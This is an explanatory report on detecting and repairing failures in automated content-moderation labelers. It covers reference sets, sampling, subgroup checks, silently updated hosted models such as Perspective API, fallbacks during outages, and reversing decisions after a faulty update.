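No single check detects every kind of failure, so a platform needs several.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference set, rerun at every version change | Changes in the labeler | Changes in what users post |
| Steady random sample of unflagged posts | Large falls in recall, whatever the cause | Small or brief falls |
| Flagged share for each subgroup | Errors that move from one group to another | Errors spread evenly across groups |
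| Second labeler run in parallel | A change that affects the two labelers differently | Errors that both make |
| Reference labels substituted for automated ones | Label errors that change final decisions | Failures outside the cases tested |

A fixed reference set is a collection of posts that people have labeled and nobody uses for training. The team should compare the old and new versions of the labeler on this set post by post as well as in total. Suppose the set includes 500 harmful posts and the old version catches 450. The new version also catches 450, but it misses 40 that the old one caught and catches 40 that the old one missed, so recall is 90% for both. If the newly missed posts are death threats and the newly caught ones are mild insults, the update has made the platform more dangerous.

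*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example of setting limits for a model's agreement with people. Kappa starts at 0.61. After an update it is 0.58, which passes, and after a change in numerical precision it is 0.53, which triggers a warning. A team can choose sensible limits by first rerunning the unchanged model to see how much kappa varies. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend blocking an update until it passes separate tests for each kind of risk. In their exploratory trials, such tests revealed declines that did not show up in overall scores.

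A reference set from March contains no slang from June, so the platform also needs a steady sample of new unflagged posts. Suppose reviewers check 100 a day, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at one minute each. They would find about three misses in a normal month and about 22 in a month after the faulty update. If the platform investigates whenever reviewers find nine misses in a month, it would get a false alarm about once in 15 years and would usually detect the faulty update after about 12 days. A fall in recall from 90% to 80% is much harder to detect because it would produce only about six misses a month, and the count would reach nine in roughly one month in five.

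Reviewers can calculate the flagged share for each subgroup without human labels. Suppose 50,000 of the posts are in Portuguese, and an update cuts the flagged share among them from 5.85% to 1%. If the share among all other posts rises to 6.1%, the overall share doesn't change. The drop among Portuguese posts might be an improvement, but reviewers can use it to decide which posts to check.

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, found a similar pattern in real comments. They trained a toxicity classifier on older comments and tested it on 6,500 from 2017. The share of comments it flagged fell by only 0.11 percentage points, while the share that were toxic but missed rose by 1.23 points. A measure of overall change in wording was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30, and the classifier's confidence barely fell. But the share of comments attacking people for their identity rose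 by 3.25 points, which did set off an alarm.

This check depended on human labels for identity attacks, which a live platform would have to collect. It also depended on where the alarm levels were set. In a harder test on a different dataset, the share of missed toxic comments rose by 13 percentage points, but the wording measure was 0.28, just below its alarm level.

Adding more alarms can also mean more false alarms and more work. The system that Xin and colleagues propose updates the classifier if any of seven measures exceeds its limit. If each measure had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every week, the platform would have false alarms in three or four weeks a year on average. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 people, practitioners mentioned the extra work of learning, setting up and managing monitoring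 tools.

A second labeler can run on the same posts without affecting any decision. If the two usually disagree on 6% of posts and that rises to 9%, either one of the labelers has changed or the posts have. An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues similarly rechecks labeled driving sequences where a trained model's predictions differ sharply from the labels. This finds mistakes at a scale no human review could match, but the model learned from labels of the same kind and may miss the same mistakes. The checking model can also introduce errors. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, one wrongly reported that some text had been cut off.

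Replacing the automated labels with reference labels shows whether labeling errors changed the platform's decisions. The platform could take 100 authors whose accounts it paused last week and 100 whose accounts it didn't, have people label all their posts from that week, and rerun the account rule with the new labels. If 80 of the pauses disappear, the labeler is causing most of them. If nearly all remain but moderators still consider them unfair, the rule is at fault, and a better labeler would barely help. At 20 posts per author, the labeling takes about 67 hours, so this test is more practical quarterly than daily.

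### Hosted models that change without notice

Rerunning a reference set at every version change works only if the platform knows when the version changes. Many companies use models that another company hosts, and the host may change a model without changing its name.

Perspective API is the best-documented case. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined how changes to the service affected published research. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring one well-known set of prompts with a later version changed about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. The new scores may have been more accurate, but a researcher who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken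 the effect of the update for an improvement in the model.

Perspective is due to close on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat those measurements. Anyone replacing it has until then to run both labelers on the same posts. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed point of comparison. They warn that measurements made with OpenAI's moderation service could also become impossible to repeat, because the model it offers under the name "latest" may change.

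*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes to a language model accessed through an API. Before producing a token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services return the highest of these. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token and compared the average log probabilities from one day with those from the next. Retraining or compressing a model usually shifts these averages slightly. Checking every hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

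Researchers monitored 189 hosted models (counting the same model at two providers twice) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. All but three affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked.

No provider confirmed a change, though one said it made changes regularly. The method also can't show whether a change affects anyone's labels, and only 23% of the working services on a large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. One sensible approach is to run the reference set whenever the hourly check detects a change, and on a schedule for services that don't return probabilities.

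Even the company that runs a model can have trouble identifying what changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and one instructed the model to keep its answers short. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to describe a vague, inconsistent decline.

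Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and finding its cause took more than a week. The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company reversed all three changes, the earliest after 34 days, and said it would use broader tests and more gradual releases. Releasing one change at a time to a small share of users makes it easier to tell which change caused a complaint.

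### Stopping instead of falling back silently

When a component fails, a system can stop, use a substitute openly or use one silently. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes guides to AI tools. The pipeline first scans 11 YouTube channels and 8 Reddit forums and scores possible topics. It stops if the list of channels is missing, the scan finds no videos, fewer than five channels return results, or the scanner fails and the system resorts to a web search. Every list of topics begins with a report on how the scan went.

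The rules cite an earlier incident in which the system built its list from a substitute source. The list missed a directly relevant topic but still looked authoritative, so the rules treat a silent fallback as the worst possible outcome. They still allow some partial failures. Six of the 11 channels could return nothing without stopping the pipeline, and an editor would have to notice the missing results in the opening report.

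Stopping the pipeline does this project little harm. In a later version, a guide cost $1.35 on average and took 4 to 10 minutes of computer time, so a stop mainly delays the guide and takes up the time of whoever repairs the scanner. Hernandez and colleagues don't report how often the pipeline stopped or how long the delays lasted.

A social platform that stops publishing posts when its labeler fails can delay many harmless ones. Suppose users submit 40,000 posts during the outage, 400 of them harmful, and a working labeler would catch 360 of those. Holding all the posts until the labeler recovers keeps the 360 from appearing but delays 39,600 harmless posts. This is worthwhile only if showing a harmful post during the outage is more than 110 times as bad as delaying a harmless one.

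The platform might reasonably publish the posts and use a keyword list in the meantime. If the list catches 30% of harmful posts, it misses 280, whereas the labeler would miss 40. If the database stores the list's results as ordinary labels, the training-data team will unknowingly accept those 280 posts. If it records "keyword list" as the source, the team can leave out the whole batch, and the platform can recheck the posts once the labeler is working.

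### Repairing the damage

Suppose version 3.3 of the harm labeler is the faulty update from the table, and the daily sample exposes it after 12 days and about 400,000 posts. The repair has six steps:

1. Halt the actions that do the most harm. The platform stops pausing accounts, delays the next training file and returns to version 3.2 for new posts. It saves the faulty labels before replacing them, because it needs them to find the decisions they caused.
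2. Find the affected items. The provenance records list every post that version 3.3 processed, including the ones it passed. The search must also cover actions that relied only partly on a faulty label, such as a pause based on two flags from version 3.2 and one from version 3.3.
3. Relabel the posts. Running version 3.2 on them gives the platform its usual error rates again, but not the truth, so people should check the posts behind serious decisions.
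4. Reverse the decisions. Every system in the inventory recalculates its result from the new labels, and the platform tells the people it wrongly restricted.
5. Retrain the models that learned from the faulty labels, or attach a warning to them.
6. Check that the reversals worked.

Each version flags 23,400 of the 400,000 posts, but not the same ones. If 13,200 posts have a flag from both, then 10,200 posts lose their flag and another 10,200 gain one. The platform can restore the posts that lost a flag immediately, since version 3.2 would have left them up. Moderators should read the newly flagged posts before hiding them, because about 7,800 are harmless. At one minute per post, this takes 170 hours. The total in the monthly report doesn't change, but any breakdown by language or subject might.

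Some effects are impossible to reverse. A post about a concert is useless if it reappears after the concert. Compensation may then be the only remedy left. Anthropic, for example, reset usage limits for all subscribers after fixing the Claude Code problems.

Finding the affected items can also be difficult if a company deliberately keeps few records. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic's privacy practices made it harder to investigate an earlier series of bugs. A company can make the search easier while still protecting privacy by storing the labeler's version and the action taken but not the text, although it then can't relabel the items.

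Correcting the training file doesn't correct a model that has already learned from it. One participant in the study by Gopinath and colleagues compared this to drawing a line through a set of points and then removing one person's point, which leaves a line that still predicts that person's value. In this example, version 3.3 let about 2,800 harmful posts into the training text, where version 3.2 would have let in 400. A small-model test like the one for filters can help the team decide whether the difference justifies retraining the large model. Until then, the large model's record should list the faulty version, and nobody should use the model's output to label new data.

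Software can do most of the final check by comparing the list of decisions to reverse with the current state of every post and account. After Discord's bug, this comparison would have shown which cleared users were still banned. A person should also open some of the restored posts as an ordinary user would, because a database may list a post as visible when the app still hides it. Even if 100 randomly chosen posts all appear correctly, up to about 3% of the 10,200 posts, or roughly 300, could still be hidden.

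The team should then add some of the posts that version 3.3 mislabeled to the reference set, so that the next update has to label them correctly before release.
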